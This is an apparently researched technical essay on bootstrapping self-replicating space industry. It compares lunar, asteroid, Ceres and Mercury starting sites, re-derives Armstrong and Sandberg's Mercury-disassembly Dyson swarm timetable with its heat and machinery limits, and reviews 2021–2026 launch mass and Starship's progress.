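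These flights still depend on operations that nobody has tried at this scale. SpaceX first caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit on 14 November 2026, though it lost the booster. No mission has yet transferred nearly as much fuel in orbit as a lunar Starship needs (Greenwood 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). SpaceX plans up to 44 launches a year from one pad at Kennedy Space Center. At that rate, the launches for one cargo landing would occupy the pad for three to four and a half months, and the Inspector General warns that the centre is not ready for such a pace.

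### The sites as places to grow

A low gear ratio helps only if the seed can grow where it lands. Here, Bennu, a carbon-rich asteroid that NASA has sampled, represents the near-Earth asteroids.

| | Moon | Bennu | Ceres | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (Earth's orbit = 1) | 1 | 0.5–1.2 | 0.13 | 4.6–10.6 |
| Gravity (Earth = 1) | 0.17 | 0.000006 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Useful material | Oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, polar ice | Carbon, iron, clays that hold water | Ice, clays, carbonates, ammonia salts | Oxygen, silicon, magnesium, sulphur |
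| Surface temperature | About −130 to 120 °C at the equator | About −70 to 115 °C | Mostly below −40 °C | About −180 to 430 °C |
| Round-trip signal delay | 2.5 seconds | Up to 39 minutes | 29–63 minutes | 10–23 minutes |
| Trip time | 3–5 days | About 2 years | 15 months | 3.5 months, or 6–7 years with flybys |
| Wait between cheap launch dates | Days | About 6 years | 15 months | About 4 months |

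Mercury has by far the most solar power, and Armstrong and Sandberg chose it for dismantling, but it is a difficult place to start. At noon near the equator, the ground gives off almost 14 kilowatts of heat per square metre, some 20 times what a radiator at 57 °C can emit from one side. Factories would have to shield their radiators from the ground, stay near the poles, or keep moving with the line between day and night, which travels along the equator at about walking pace. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core. The surface rock contains only 1 or 2 percent iron, compared with 13 percent in the soil of the lunar maria.

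At Ceres, a solar panel gets about an eighth of the light it would get near Earth, so it takes almost eight times as long to generate as much energy as went into making it. Mirrors can concentrate the light, but the factory has to make those too.

AI that can run the factory on site would make signal delay much less important. It would not change the launch dates, which matter a great deal while the seed still needs parts from Earth. The asteroids that are easiest to reach tend to have orbits like Earth's, so they drift slowly relative to Earth and take several years to return to the same relative position. Bennu orbits the Sun in about 1.2 years and lines up with Earth about every six years.

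Suppose a 10-tonne seed on such an asteroid doubles every year at 95 percent closure. It would grow to 640 tonnes before the next favorable launch date and use about 32 tonnes of imported parts along the way, so the first shipment would have to weigh 42 tonnes. On the Moon, those parts could arrive as the factory needed them, and engineers could change the order when something unexpected broke.

Spare parts add to the mass that must be launched. Metzger estimates that a nuclear-powered ice mine on the Moon would need spares equal to 28 percent of its mass each year if robots had to replace whole machines, but about 3.9 percent if they could replace modules that each make up a tenth of a machine. Over six years, the spares would weigh 1.7 times as much as the mine in the first case and about a quarter as much in the second.

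### Starting at an asteroid

Proposals to start at an asteroid usually assume there will be no supply problem. The probe in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, for example, brings all its hard-to-make parts. Such a plan must also assume that one body contains nearly everything the machines need, that they can dig and process the material in almost no gravity, and that they can cope with surprises.

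Sample-return missions give good evidence that some asteroids are much richer in carbon and nitrogen than lunar soil. Japan's Hayabusa2 brought back 5.4 grams of the asteroid Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back 121.6 grams of Bennu in 2023. The Bennu material is about 4.6 percent carbon and 0.24 percent nitrogen, and much of it is clay containing bound water. At 93 percent recovery, extracting a tonne of carbon would take about 23 tonnes of Bennu material or 10,300 tonnes of soil from the lunar maria. A tonne of nitrogen would take about 450 tonnes of Bennu material or 11,300 tonnes of mare soil.

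Copper is less of a problem too. Meteorites of a similar type contain about 130 parts per million, roughly nine times as much as maria soil. But they contain less than 1 percent aluminium, compared with 7 percent in maria soil, so an asteroid factory would have less metal for wires, though plenty of plastic to insulate them. It would probably need somewhat different machines from a lunar factory.

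The missions also suggest that asteroid material would be hard to handle. When OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu, its arm sank about half a metre into rubble that barely resisted. Stones then wedged the collector's lid open, and some of the sample drifted away. Hayabusa2 fired a 2-kilogram copper projectile into Ryugu and made a crater about 14 metres across, which suggests that the surface has almost no strength. Digging should therefore be easy, but an excavator would be hard to keep in place because pushing down would lift it off the surface. Gravity on Bennu is so weak that a 100-tonne factory would weigh about as much as 600 grams does on Earth.

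Low gravity also makes processing harder. Blue Origin's lunar reactor relies on gravity to make oxygen bubble out of molten soil, and on Bennu the bubbles would hardly rise. Spinning the plant could replace gravity, but would add mass and require large bearings. Nobody has yet refined even a kilogram of asteroid material in space.

An asteroid's size matters less at first. Bennu has a mass of about 73 million tonnes, so a 100-tonne seed could double 19 times before it weighed nearly as much as the asteroid, though it would manage fewer doublings in practice because much of the rock would be waste. The main belt contains more than 10¹⁸ tonnes. Near-Earth asteroids look attractive as a source of carbon and nitrogen for industry elsewhere, but much less so as a place to learn to run a factory without people.

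### Sending the next seed from the Moon

Metzger and colleagues want to use the Moon as a stepping stone to the main belt. In their plan, the fifth generation of lunar industry sets aside material for six spacecraft. Each has a dry mass of 20 tonnes and carries 12 tonnes of cargo, for a total of 72 tonnes of factory equipment and robots. The loaded fleet weighs 192 tonnes without propellant, so reaching Ceres takes

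192 × (e^(9.5 / 4.46) − 1) ≈ 1,420 tonnes

of hydrogen and oxygen. That is about 1,400 tonnes, or 2.8 percent of the fluids that the six generations produce. The result depends on how light the ships are. If crude lunar manufacturing doubled their dry mass, the fleet would need about 2,300 tonnes.

The plan also requires the faster of the two lunar build-ups, because the half-speed one ends with less equipment than the 192 tonnes that would leave for the belt. The faster one could easily spare that much.

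Sending the same 72 tonnes from Earth could take anything from 180 to 1,600 tonnes in low Earth orbit.

| How the shipment travels | Earth-launched mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| The same six ships, with all propellant from Earth | 1,610 |
| Three hydrogen stages that drop their tanks | 710 |
| The same six ships, refuelled with lunar propellant on the way | About 390 |
| Electric propulsion | About 180 |
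| Ships, equipment and propellant all from the Moon | Less than 1, once the lunar industry exists |

The third row uses two figures from Metzger. Cargo can make up about 48 percent of a rocket's mass when it leaves the Moon for a high, elongated orbit around Earth, compared with 2 percent when it leaves Earth for the same orbit. A lunar propellant plant can produce on the order of 100 times its own mass. Refuelling the six ships in that orbit would take 740 tonnes of lunar propellant. To deliver it, about 1,540 tonnes would have to leave the Moon, which a plant of about 15 tonnes could supply. About 60 tonnes of the total in the table is for landing that plant, and the rest is for the ships, their cargo and the propellant they need to reach the refuelling orbit.

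Building up the full-speed lunar industry takes 164 tonnes in low Earth orbit at a gear ratio of 4, about as much as sending one seed to the asteroid belt by electric propulsion. If Metzger and colleagues' plan called for only one factory in the belt, starting on the Moon would save little or no launch mass. The savings begin with the second shipment, because Earth sends almost nothing for that one or any after it. Starting on the Moon would also test the machines first in a place where replacement parts can arrive within days.

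Lunar propellant could help even if all the equipment came from Earth. Metzger estimates that it could cut the launches for a large campaign to settle Mars by a factor of up to nine. Refuelling in a distant orbit around the Moon, instead of bringing the propellant down to low Earth orbit, could reduce its cost by another 30 percent.

The Moon's limited supply of hydrogen is a reason for industry to move elsewhere eventually. The belt shipment would use roughly 1,800 tonnes of lunar ice if engines burn six tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of hydrogen. That is little if the poles hold hundreds of millions of tonnes, as some estimates suggest, but nobody knows how much of it machines can reach. Metzger and colleagues want the centre of industry to move to the asteroids as soon as possible because the ice will run out.

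They forecast very fast growth there. If the industry's energy use triples every year, it passes that of the United States in 11 years and exceeds it a million-fold after another 12. At Ceres, tripling every year would require solar panels that generate the energy used to make them in under 11 months. The same panels would take about six weeks in full sunlight near Earth. Binder's minimal panels, which take about ten days on the ground, would be fast enough. They need a lot of plastic film, and carbon-rich asteroids are a much better place to make it than the Moon.

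## Taking Mercury apart: what the argument says about its first hardware

Mercury is the hardest of these four destinations to reach, but the best-known argument for enormous growth from a small start begins there. Launching probes at other galaxies would take a great deal of energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose to get from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, made from Mercury's material. They calculate that an automated industry starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could take the whole planet apart in 31 years and 85 days.

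The calculation tracks energy and gives no mass for the machines that dig, refine and launch, so that square kilometre is not the whole seed.

The argument appears in a preprint from March 2013 and builds on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. Armstrong (2018) says in a conference talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, that Bradbury died before taking it further. The journal version reportedly cuts the eight pages on the launch phase, including the disassembly of Mercury, to one paragraph. Its abstract still calls Dyson spheres feasible given better automation, but Armstrong and Sandberg name deceleration and collisions with particles in space as the issues they analysed extensively. The 31-year figure therefore rests on the preprint alone, though its arithmetic is easy to check.

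### The loop and its assumptions

Industry on Mercury mines material and launches it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to the planet to support more mining. Most of each collector is a lightweight mirror that concentrates sunlight on a heat engine or solar cell.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the mass available for collectors by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere around the Sun at the planet's average distance. The sphere has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres, which gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They think a real collector would more likely be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts.

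The timetable depends on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as usable energy.
2. The first power source is a 1 km² array of solar panels, constructed on Mercury itself.
3. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
4. Turning material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years.
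5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Armstrong and Sandberg call these conservative and say that the details hardly matter as long as the loop closes, because exponential growth then completes the disassembly in a few cycles. In the talk, Armstrong calls completing the loop "the main assumption" and adds that the industry builds its mining equipment and factories as it goes along, which is nearly everything a seed would have to do.

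### The calculation by hand

Sunlight at Mercury's average distance delivers about 9.1 kilowatts per square metre. One cycle of the loop then goes as follows:

1 km² × 9.1 kW/m² × 1/3 ≈ 3 gigawatts of usable power

3 GW × 1/10 ÷ 9 MJ/kg ≈ 34 kilograms launched per second

34 kg/s × 5 years ≈ 5.3 million tonnes launched

5.3 million tonnes × 1/2 ÷ 3.92 kg/m² ≈ 680 km² of new collectors

Every five years, then, the collecting area grows by a factor of about 680.

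| Year | Collectors (km²) | Usable power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 680 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 460,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 15 | 310 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 30 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶, the full swarm | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

If it ran in full, the sixth cycle would produce more than twice the area the swarm needs, so six cycles are enough. They take 30 years, which is very close to the published figure.

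This version is slightly generous, because it counts material dug on the last day of a cycle as a working collector the next morning. If every kilogram has to wait its full five years, the area after t years, in square kilometres, is

A(t) = Σ kⁿ (t − 5n)ⁿ / n!

where k is 136 per year and the sum includes every n for which 5n is less than t. On this stricter reckoning, mining takes about 36 years and the last collectors start work five years later. The paper's 31 years falls between the two versions.

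The stricter version also fits the delay equation that Binder uses for factories on Earth, g = r × e^(−gτ). With r at 136 per year and a delay τ of five years, the growth rate g is 0.985 per year, so the doubling time is about 8.4 months. Nearly all of that time comes from the delay, because a collector powers the launch of enough material for another collector in less than three days, but the new one takes five years to arrive.

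The lag therefore matters far more than the energy figures.

| Lag between mining and working collector | Doubling time | Time to mine the whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 years |
| 5 years | 8.4 months | 36 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |

By comparison, with a five-year lag, making the collectors ten times less efficient extends the mining from 36 years to about 59. Armstrong and Sandberg are right that their efficiency does not change the result much.

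Five years could be too long or too short. Armstrong thinks a civilisation that could do this would need 15 years or less for the whole planet, which corresponds to a lag of about 20 months. A factory that has made thousands of identical mirrors could plausibly make the next one within weeks. But Armstrong and Sandberg apply the same five years to the first cycle, when nobody has yet refined any of Mercury's rock. They set the lag by comparing it with Mercury's 88-day orbit, which is a reasonable guide to how long it takes to move a collector into place, but not to how long it takes to get a new kind of refinery working.

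### The hardware the calculation leaves out

The array is the only starting equipment with a stated size. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, it would weigh 3,920 tonnes. It is supposed to be built on Mercury, so something must already be there to build it. NASA's 1980 lunar factory would make about 50 tonnes of machinery a year, so it would need 78 years to produce that mass unless it first built copies of itself. Armstrong guesses that the whole world could do it in about 15 years if it wanted to.

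Once the array is running, it launches 34 kilograms a second, or a little over a million tonnes a year. Machines have to dig and refine all of this material and turn half of it into collectors. Published designs for lunar equipment give a rough idea of how much machinery this takes. The table scales them up in proportion, and its last column does the same for an array of about 1,500 square metres, which is 680 times smaller.

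| Yardstick | What one tonne of equipment handles in a year | Machinery for 1 km² (tonnes) | Machinery for 1,500 m² (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's factory, by output | 0.5 tonnes of machinery | 1,100,000 | 1,600 |
| Metzger and colleagues' seed, by output | 3.3 tonnes of parts | 160,000 | 240 |
| Metzger and colleagues' seed, by soil | 16 tonnes of soil | 68,000 | 100 |
| NASA's factory, by soil | 22.5 tonnes of soil | 47,000 | 70 |
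| Shubov's pipe-making machine, by output | 180 tonnes of steel pipe | 2,900 | 4 |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because NASA's factory makes complicated machines and a mirror is simple. The bottom row is certainly too optimistic, because it covers only the shaping of already-refined steel, and a single machine for that weighs more than five times the row's 4 tonnes. The rows in between suggest that a seed to match the paper's first array would weigh between 50,000 and 160,000 tonnes. Each tonne on Mercury requires 11 to 47 tonnes in low Earth orbit, so even a 50,000-tonne seed would mean launching more than half a million tonnes.

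An industry of this size could use specialised equipment, which could make the seed much lighter. If that equipment were ten times as productive, the seed would weigh 5,000 to 16,000 tonnes. But the estimate leaves out the launchers, the receivers for beamed power and any chip production, all of which would add to the mass.

A third of Mercury's sunlight provides enough energy at this stage, but the first array would lack machinery to power. The assumptions allow about 80 megajoules for processing each kilogram launched. Metzger and colleagues' seed uses roughly 12 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of soil, and NASA's factory uses about 80 at the top of its estimated range.

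*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), a Mars-based study, does account for the number of launchers. It limits each mass driver, or launch track, to one launch every five seconds, so with a single driver, extra power from the swarm cannot speed up the launches. The study then adds one driver a year and describes the resulting growth as exponential, but adding drivers at a steady rate makes the total number of launches grow only with the square of time.

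The published version, *Review and Viability of a Dyson Swarm*, plans more than 5.5 billion satellites and 4.17 km² of mirrors on the ground. If each launch carries one satellite, a single driver would need about 870 years to launch them all. Adding a driver every year cuts that to about 41 years, which fits the paper's estimate that the swarm could match the world's 2019 power use within fifty years. For exponential growth, the industry would have to build new drivers in proportion to its size, as Armstrong and Sandberg implicitly assume.

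Sandberg has acknowledged the gap. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, he calls NASA's lunar factory study "ancient by now" and lists better designs for self-replicating installations among the analyses he would most like to see, since they would give "firmer numbers of seed sizes and replication times". But he gives this work one star for priority and gives three to the distribution of large interstellar dust particles. That ranking makes sense for studying whether probes can cross a galaxy, but it should be reversed for working out what must leave Earth first.

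### A much smaller start

By the same arithmetic, the machinery need not all be sent at once. An array of 1,500 square metres would grow to 1 km² in one cycle, so starting 680 times smaller would add about five years, or between six and seven on the stricter reckoning.

Such an array would provide about 4.5 megawatts and weigh about 6 tonnes. By the two soil-based measures, the machines to go with it would weigh 70 to 100 tonnes, about as much as NASA's factory. The match is partly a coincidence, since nobody chose 1 km² with a lunar factory in mind, but it puts the Mercury plan within the range of the lunar designs. Shrinking the seed by a further factor of 680 would save another 100 tonnes or so and add one more cycle, but the seed would then weigh about 150 kilograms, far less than any published design that uses familiar machinery.

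Mass drivers are a good example of equipment that doesn't shrink with the seed. Their length depends on the launch speed and on how hard they accelerate the cargo:

length = v² / 2a

Escaping Mercury requires a speed of 4.25 kilometres per second. A track that accelerates payloads at 100 times Earth's gravity must be 9.2 kilometres long to reach that speed, whether it launches 34 kilograms or 50 grams per second. Even at 10 kilograms per metre, which would be extraordinarily light, the track would weigh 92 tonnes, nearly doubling the mass of a 100-tonne seed.

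The seed can avoid this by not launching anything at first. By day, Mercury's ground gets as much sunlight as a collector in nearby orbit. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a detailed critique of the plan, asks how far an industry could get with surface panels alone, but it gives the sunlight falling on the planet as 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is about 26 times too low. Mercury's disc covers 18.7 million square kilometres and intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. At an efficiency of one third, panels on the ground could supply more than 3,000 times the power humanity uses today before anyone needed a collector in space. The industry could build its first mass driver from local metal long before then.

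Night on Mercury lasts about 88 Earth days, so panels on the ground work half the time at best. In a loop that doubles every 8.4 months, losing half of the first array's power delays growth by 8.4 months. Storing enough energy to keep a furnace hot through the night would be harder than accepting that delay, which is another reason to start near a pole.

### How fast the machines would have to multiply

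The machinery must grow along with the collectors throughout the disassembly. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, most of Mercury's mass is removed in the last four years. Removing it that fast requires processing about 8 × 10¹⁹ tonnes a year. If each tonne of equipment processes 16 tonnes of soil a year, that takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of machines, or 1.6 percent of Mercury's mass.

There is enough metal for that, and the machines can become collectors at the end. The difficulty is how long they take to make. The table shows how long different seeds would take to reach this size.

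| Doubling time of the machinery | From 100 tonnes | From 68,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 8.4 months | 39 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 56 years | 46 years |
| 2 years | 111 years | 92 years |
| 5 years | 278 years | 230 years |

If machines can double in about eight months, the energy model gives roughly the right timetable. If they take two years, as NASA's factory does in calendar time, a shortage of miners will hold up the collectors for most of the century. The claim that the details don't matter holds for energy efficiency but not for the equipment's doubling time, because the whole schedule scales with it.

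On the other hand, a seed that doubles every five years at first would probably improve over two centuries, and AGI should make it improve much sooner. Still, calling 31 years conservative seems hard to defend without an estimate of how fast a mining machine can make another.

The machinery would also be too massive to rely on imports, since even one billionth of its mass would be about 5 billion tonnes to launch from Earth. The industry must therefore eventually reach complete closure, though its materials can come from anywhere in the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that Mercury might lack some elements and that the industry might have to mine them elsewhere.

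### Getting the power to the planet

The most common objection to the plan is about heat. Armstrong and Sandberg's graph ends at roughly 10²⁴ watts, about 0.3 percent of the Sun's output, all of it meant for Mercury, which is only 4,880 kilometres across.

Some critics say that physics forbids this outright. In a comment on Rational Animations' script for a YouTube video about the paper, one reader points out that no mirror or lens can make sunlight brighter than it is at the Sun's surface. The principle is right, but the commenter's number is wrong. The commenter divides the Sun's output by 200 billion, supposedly the square of the ratio between the Sun's radius and Mercury's, and gets a limit of 2 × 10¹⁸ watts. The Sun is about 285 times as wide as Mercury, so the square is about 81,000 and the limit is 4.7 × 10²¹ watts.

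That is still 200 times too little for the paper's last few years. However, the limit applies only to concentrated sunlight. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors convert the energy before beaming it to Mercury, and a microwave beam or laser can be far more intense than the sunlight that powers it. But the collectors must radiate most of the energy away as waste heat where they are.

Aiming the beam is also manageable. A transmitter about 600 metres wide on the far side of the swarm could keep a microwave beam with a one-centimetre wavelength within Mercury's disc, although the Sun would block the most direct line.

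Receiving the power is much harder. At 10²⁴ watts, every square metre of Mercury's side facing the beam would have to take in about 50 gigawatts, the output of roughly 50 large nuclear reactors. If receivers can handle 10 kilowatts per square metre, slightly more than the sunlight there, Mercury can accept about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. By the stricter calculation, the swarm reaches that level after 20 years.

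### Getting rid of the heat

Even perfect receivers would leave the problem of waste heat. A surface of area S and temperature T radiates at most

P = σ S T⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. If 10²⁴ watts turned into heat on Mercury, the ground would have to reach about 22,000 kelvin to radiate it away, almost four times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates how long disassembly would take if the ground had to stay below a given temperature. Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the critique assumes one joule of waste heat for each joule of lifting. The table repeats that calculation. Its last column follows the critique's suggestion of thinner collectors, using the film a thousandth of a millimetre thick that Armstrong and Sandberg mention. Collectors that thin would use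 only about 0.1 percent of the planet.

| Ground temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Time to lift all of Mercury | Time to lift enough for a thin film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 years | 22 years |
| 2,000 K, where iron and rock melt | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 840 years | 1.4 years |
| 3,000 K, where they boil | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 170 years | 3 months |
| 4,000 K, where the most heat-resistant solid melts | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 52 years | 1 month |

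The critique's assumption here is more generous than the paper's, which is that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If the other nine tenths became heat on the ground, every time in the table would be nine times longer. Processing in orbit would avoid most of that.

This seems to rule out taking Mercury apart in 31 years. Even with launch machinery that works at 1,000 kelvin, which would be remarkable, the job would take 13,000 years. Burying the heat doesn't help either. If engineers could spread 10²⁴ watts evenly through Mercury, the planet would still warm by about 22 degrees an hour, and heat actually travels only about 25 metres through rock in a decade.

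Other proposals in the critique move the heat off the planet. In one, machines toss material a few hundred metres up, where a heavy metal scoop in a fast orbit catches it. The impact heats the scoop, which can cool in space. The method is only about 50% energy efficient, and nobody has worked out whether a scoop would survive. A network of radiators held up by rings that circle the planet might also work, but either idea would need its own feasibility study.

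The heat objection rules out the last part of the growth curve but not the early part, so it matters much less for the first shipment. If the ground may average no more than 500 kelvin (227 °C), Mercury could still shed about 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat after allowing for the sunlight it absorbs. By the stricter calculation, the industry reaches that limit after about 19 years, when the collectors already built or on their way can supply more than 800,000 times humanity's present power use.

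### Reaching the iron

Metal makes up about 70 percent of Mercury, and its concentration in the core affects the plan at both ends.

At the start, the seed has only iron-poor surface rock to use. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that he and Armstrong had checked a "steampunk" version of the swarm, in which iron mirrors focus sunlight on boilers that drive turbines. It showed that large-scale power is possible even if the planet lacks the elements for solar cells. But if the seed used only iron for its mirrors, it could turn only about 1.5 percent of what it launched into mirrors, instead of half. The first cycle would yield about 20 km² of collectors rather than 680, and the full swarm would take 13 cycles instead of six. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest making the early collectors from other materials. This seems feasible because silicon, magnesium and some aluminium are available, but the seed's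 refinery would then be quite different from later ones.

Eventually the miners reach a core that is partly molten. Armstrong and Sandberg list cooling it as a concern, and add that the industry might harvest its heat. Cooling is a fixed cost, as Rational Animations says, but a large one. If the planet averages 1,500 degrees above a workable temperature, and each kilogram holds 500 joules per degree, it contains about 2.5 × 10²⁹ joules of excess heat. With its surface at 1,000 kelvin, the planet would take almost 1,900 years to radiate that away. Launching the metal hot and letting it cool in orbit would be far quicker, if someone can build a mass driver that launches containers of liquid iron.

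In the paper's schedule, the core becomes a problem only in about the last 15 months, when mining removes the final 70 percent of the planet's mass. An industry that mined only the crust would still have far more material than a thin-film swarm needs.

Armstrong expects that people would use large asteroids instead of Mercury, with better materials and much thinner collectors. The asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass, but that is about seven times what the film needs. Asteroids are also easier to keep cool, since they are small and far apart. Needing a thousand times less material reduces the machinery by the same factor and saves about ten doublings, but it does not make the first set of machines any lighter.

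## How much rockets lift now, and how much is planned

Rockets launched a record payload of about 2,900 tonnes in 2025, not counting Starship's test flights. Two-thirds of that was for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet constellation. The total for 2026 will probably be lower. SpaceX wants Starship to multiply the annual total hundreds or even thousands of times, but Starship first reached orbit only in September.

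### What counts as mass to orbit

Catalogues normally count payload, meaning satellites, probes, crew capsules and cargo, but not the rocket's upper stage, even if it stays in orbit. Vehicles that are partly rocket and partly spacecraft are harder to classify. Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, Jonathan's Space Pages, counts every Space Shuttle orbiter as payload, although the orbiters were designed to return to Earth. According to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), a tally built from that catalogue, the shuttle programme accounts for 15,643 tonnes, about a third of all the mass ever sent up.

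Starship causes the same problem, because the catalogue lists the mass of the ship itself for each Starship flight. Kadoa therefore leaves Starship out and gets 2,867 tonnes for 2025. McDowell's total of 3,194 tonnes is 327 tonnes higher. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) reports that McDowell's launch count for the year includes three Starship tests that nearly reached orbit, and 327 tonnes is about the mass of three empty ships. If those ships explain the difference, about a tenth of McDowell's total was not cargo. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives a lower total of 2,712 tonnes. The consultancy estimates a spacecraft's mass when its owner does not publish it.

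How much a rocket can lift also depends on the orbit. Kadoa notes that 79 percent of Europe's payload over the years went towards geostationary orbit, and that a rocket can send only about half as much there as to low Earth orbit. The difference hardly affects recent world totals, because Starlink satellites are in low Earth orbit.

| Year | Launch attempts | Payload in McDowell's tally (tonnes) | Payload without Starship (tonnes) | SpaceX's Falcon rockets (tonnes) | Starlink's share of Falcon mass |
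|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 223 | – | about 1,750 | 1,242 | 82% |
| 2024 | 263 | 2,539 | about 2,250 | 1,763 | 83% |
| 2025 | 329 | 3,194 | 2,867 | 2,330 | 84% |
| 2026, to 14 November | 226 by about late September | – | about 2,200 | 1,683 | 77% |

The rounded figures are estimates. Rockets other than SpaceX's carried roughly 450 tonnes in 2021 and 537 in 2025, so the estimates for 2023 and 2024 are the Falcon figure for each year plus 500 tonnes. For 2026, Kadoa puts Starlink at 77 percent of the Falcon mass of 1,683 tonnes and 59 percent of the world total, so the world total is about 2,200 tonnes (1,683 × 0.77 / 0.59).

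### Most of it belongs to one company

SpaceX carried 81 percent of the world's payload in 2025 by Kadoa's count and 82 percent by BryceTech's. The next largest provider on BryceTech's list carried 262 tonnes, less than an eighth of SpaceX's total. The gap is partly because SpaceX carries more per launch. Falcon rockets averaged 14 tonnes per launch, while China made 92 launch attempts and, according to Aviation Week, put 338 tons of its own payloads into orbit, less than 4 tons per attempt.

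Excluding Starlink, the world launched only 909 tonnes in 2025. That includes every other communications network, all military and weather satellites, all science missions, and the capsules and cargo ships that serve the space stations. By number, 83 percent of the spacecraft launched that year were for communications, 10 percent for observing the Earth, and 1 percent for science.

Today's rockets also have little spare capacity. A Falcon 9 that lands its booster can lift about 17.5 tonnes to low Earth orbit, so the 165 launches in 2025 could have carried at most 2,900 tonnes. They carried 2,330, and some of those payloads went to higher orbits, where the limit is lower. A large lunar cargo on today's rockets would mostly have to replace Starlink satellites, and SpaceX decides which payloads fly.

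### Growth, and the dip in 2026

McDowell's total rose by 26 percent from 2024 to 2025. At that rate the mass launched doubles every

ln 2 / ln 1.26 ≈ 3 years

The growth rate is higher when measured over a longer period. The world launched about 836 tonnes in 2021, including about 268 tonnes of Starlink, and 2,867 tonnes in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 2.2 years. Starlink accounted for most of the growth. Everything else grew from 568 to 909 tonnes, a doubling time of almost six years.

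Satellite counts overstate how fast launched mass is growing. Via Satellite (2026) reports BryceTech's finding that rockets deployed 54 percent more spacecraft in 2025 than in 2024, about twice the growth in mass.

In 2026 the growth seems to have stopped. If the rest of the year matches the average pace up to mid-November, the total without Starship will be about 2,500 tonnes, 12 percent below 2025. According to BryceTech, the first-quarter total was 647 tonnes, 18 percent more than a year earlier. Its *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) for the second quarter gives 733 tonnes, down 2 percent from a year earlier. The drop came mainly between July and mid-November, when rockets seem to have lifted about a third less per day than in the first half of the year. About a third of this year's Falcon launches still have only early mass estimates, so the size of the drop may change.

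The likely cause is a decision by SpaceX, not a shortage of rockets. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that in August the company abruptly ended Falcon 9 Starlink launches from Florida as part of its move to Starship, but continued them from California. The new satellites also provide more data capacity per tonne. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) cites SpaceX's claim that 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites add as much capacity as ten Falcon launches of the current model. Starlink could therefore keep growing for a while even as the tonnage it launches each year falls.

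Including the projection for 2026, the doubling time since 2021 is about three years. That seems reasonable for the Falcon era, but it is of little use for predicting the next few years, which depend almost entirely on whether Starship works.

### Where Starship stands in December 2026

Starship has flown 15 times. The first 13 flights were deliberately suborbital. On 28 September 2026, Flight 14 reached a roughly circular orbit 275 kilometres up and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, all of which communicated with the ground. Assuming each weighs 2 tonnes, the ship delivered 52 tonnes, about half the 100 tonnes usually advertised.

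One of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb, and SpaceX announced that the ship would not go to orbit. About ten minutes later, controllers decided that the remaining engines were healthy and went ahead, but cut the mission from about six orbits to fewer than two. On the booster, one engine shut down on the way up and another failed to relight for the return. Foust points out that such malfunctions have been an issue on several test flights.

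Flight 15 took off on 13 November with another 26 satellites. The ship circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower caught it, 22.5 hours into the flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster, Greenwood reports, because the engines stopped firing too soon on the way back and the guidance system steered it away from the tower and into the Gulf of Mexico.

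| Ability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reaching orbit | Twice |
| Delivering satellites | 26 on Flight 14, and 26 more aboard Flight 15 |
| Catching the booster | Three of the first version, none of the current one |
| Flying a booster again | Two of the first version |
| Catching the ship | Once |
| Flying a ship again | Not yet |
| Moving propellant between tanks in one ship | Several tonnes of oxygen |
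| Moving propellant from one ship to another | Not yet |

The last row matters most for the Moon, since a lunar Starship has to refuel in orbit. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, as Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains, but nobody has yet transferred hundreds of tonnes of supercold liquid. Neither of the two orbital flights involved a second ship.

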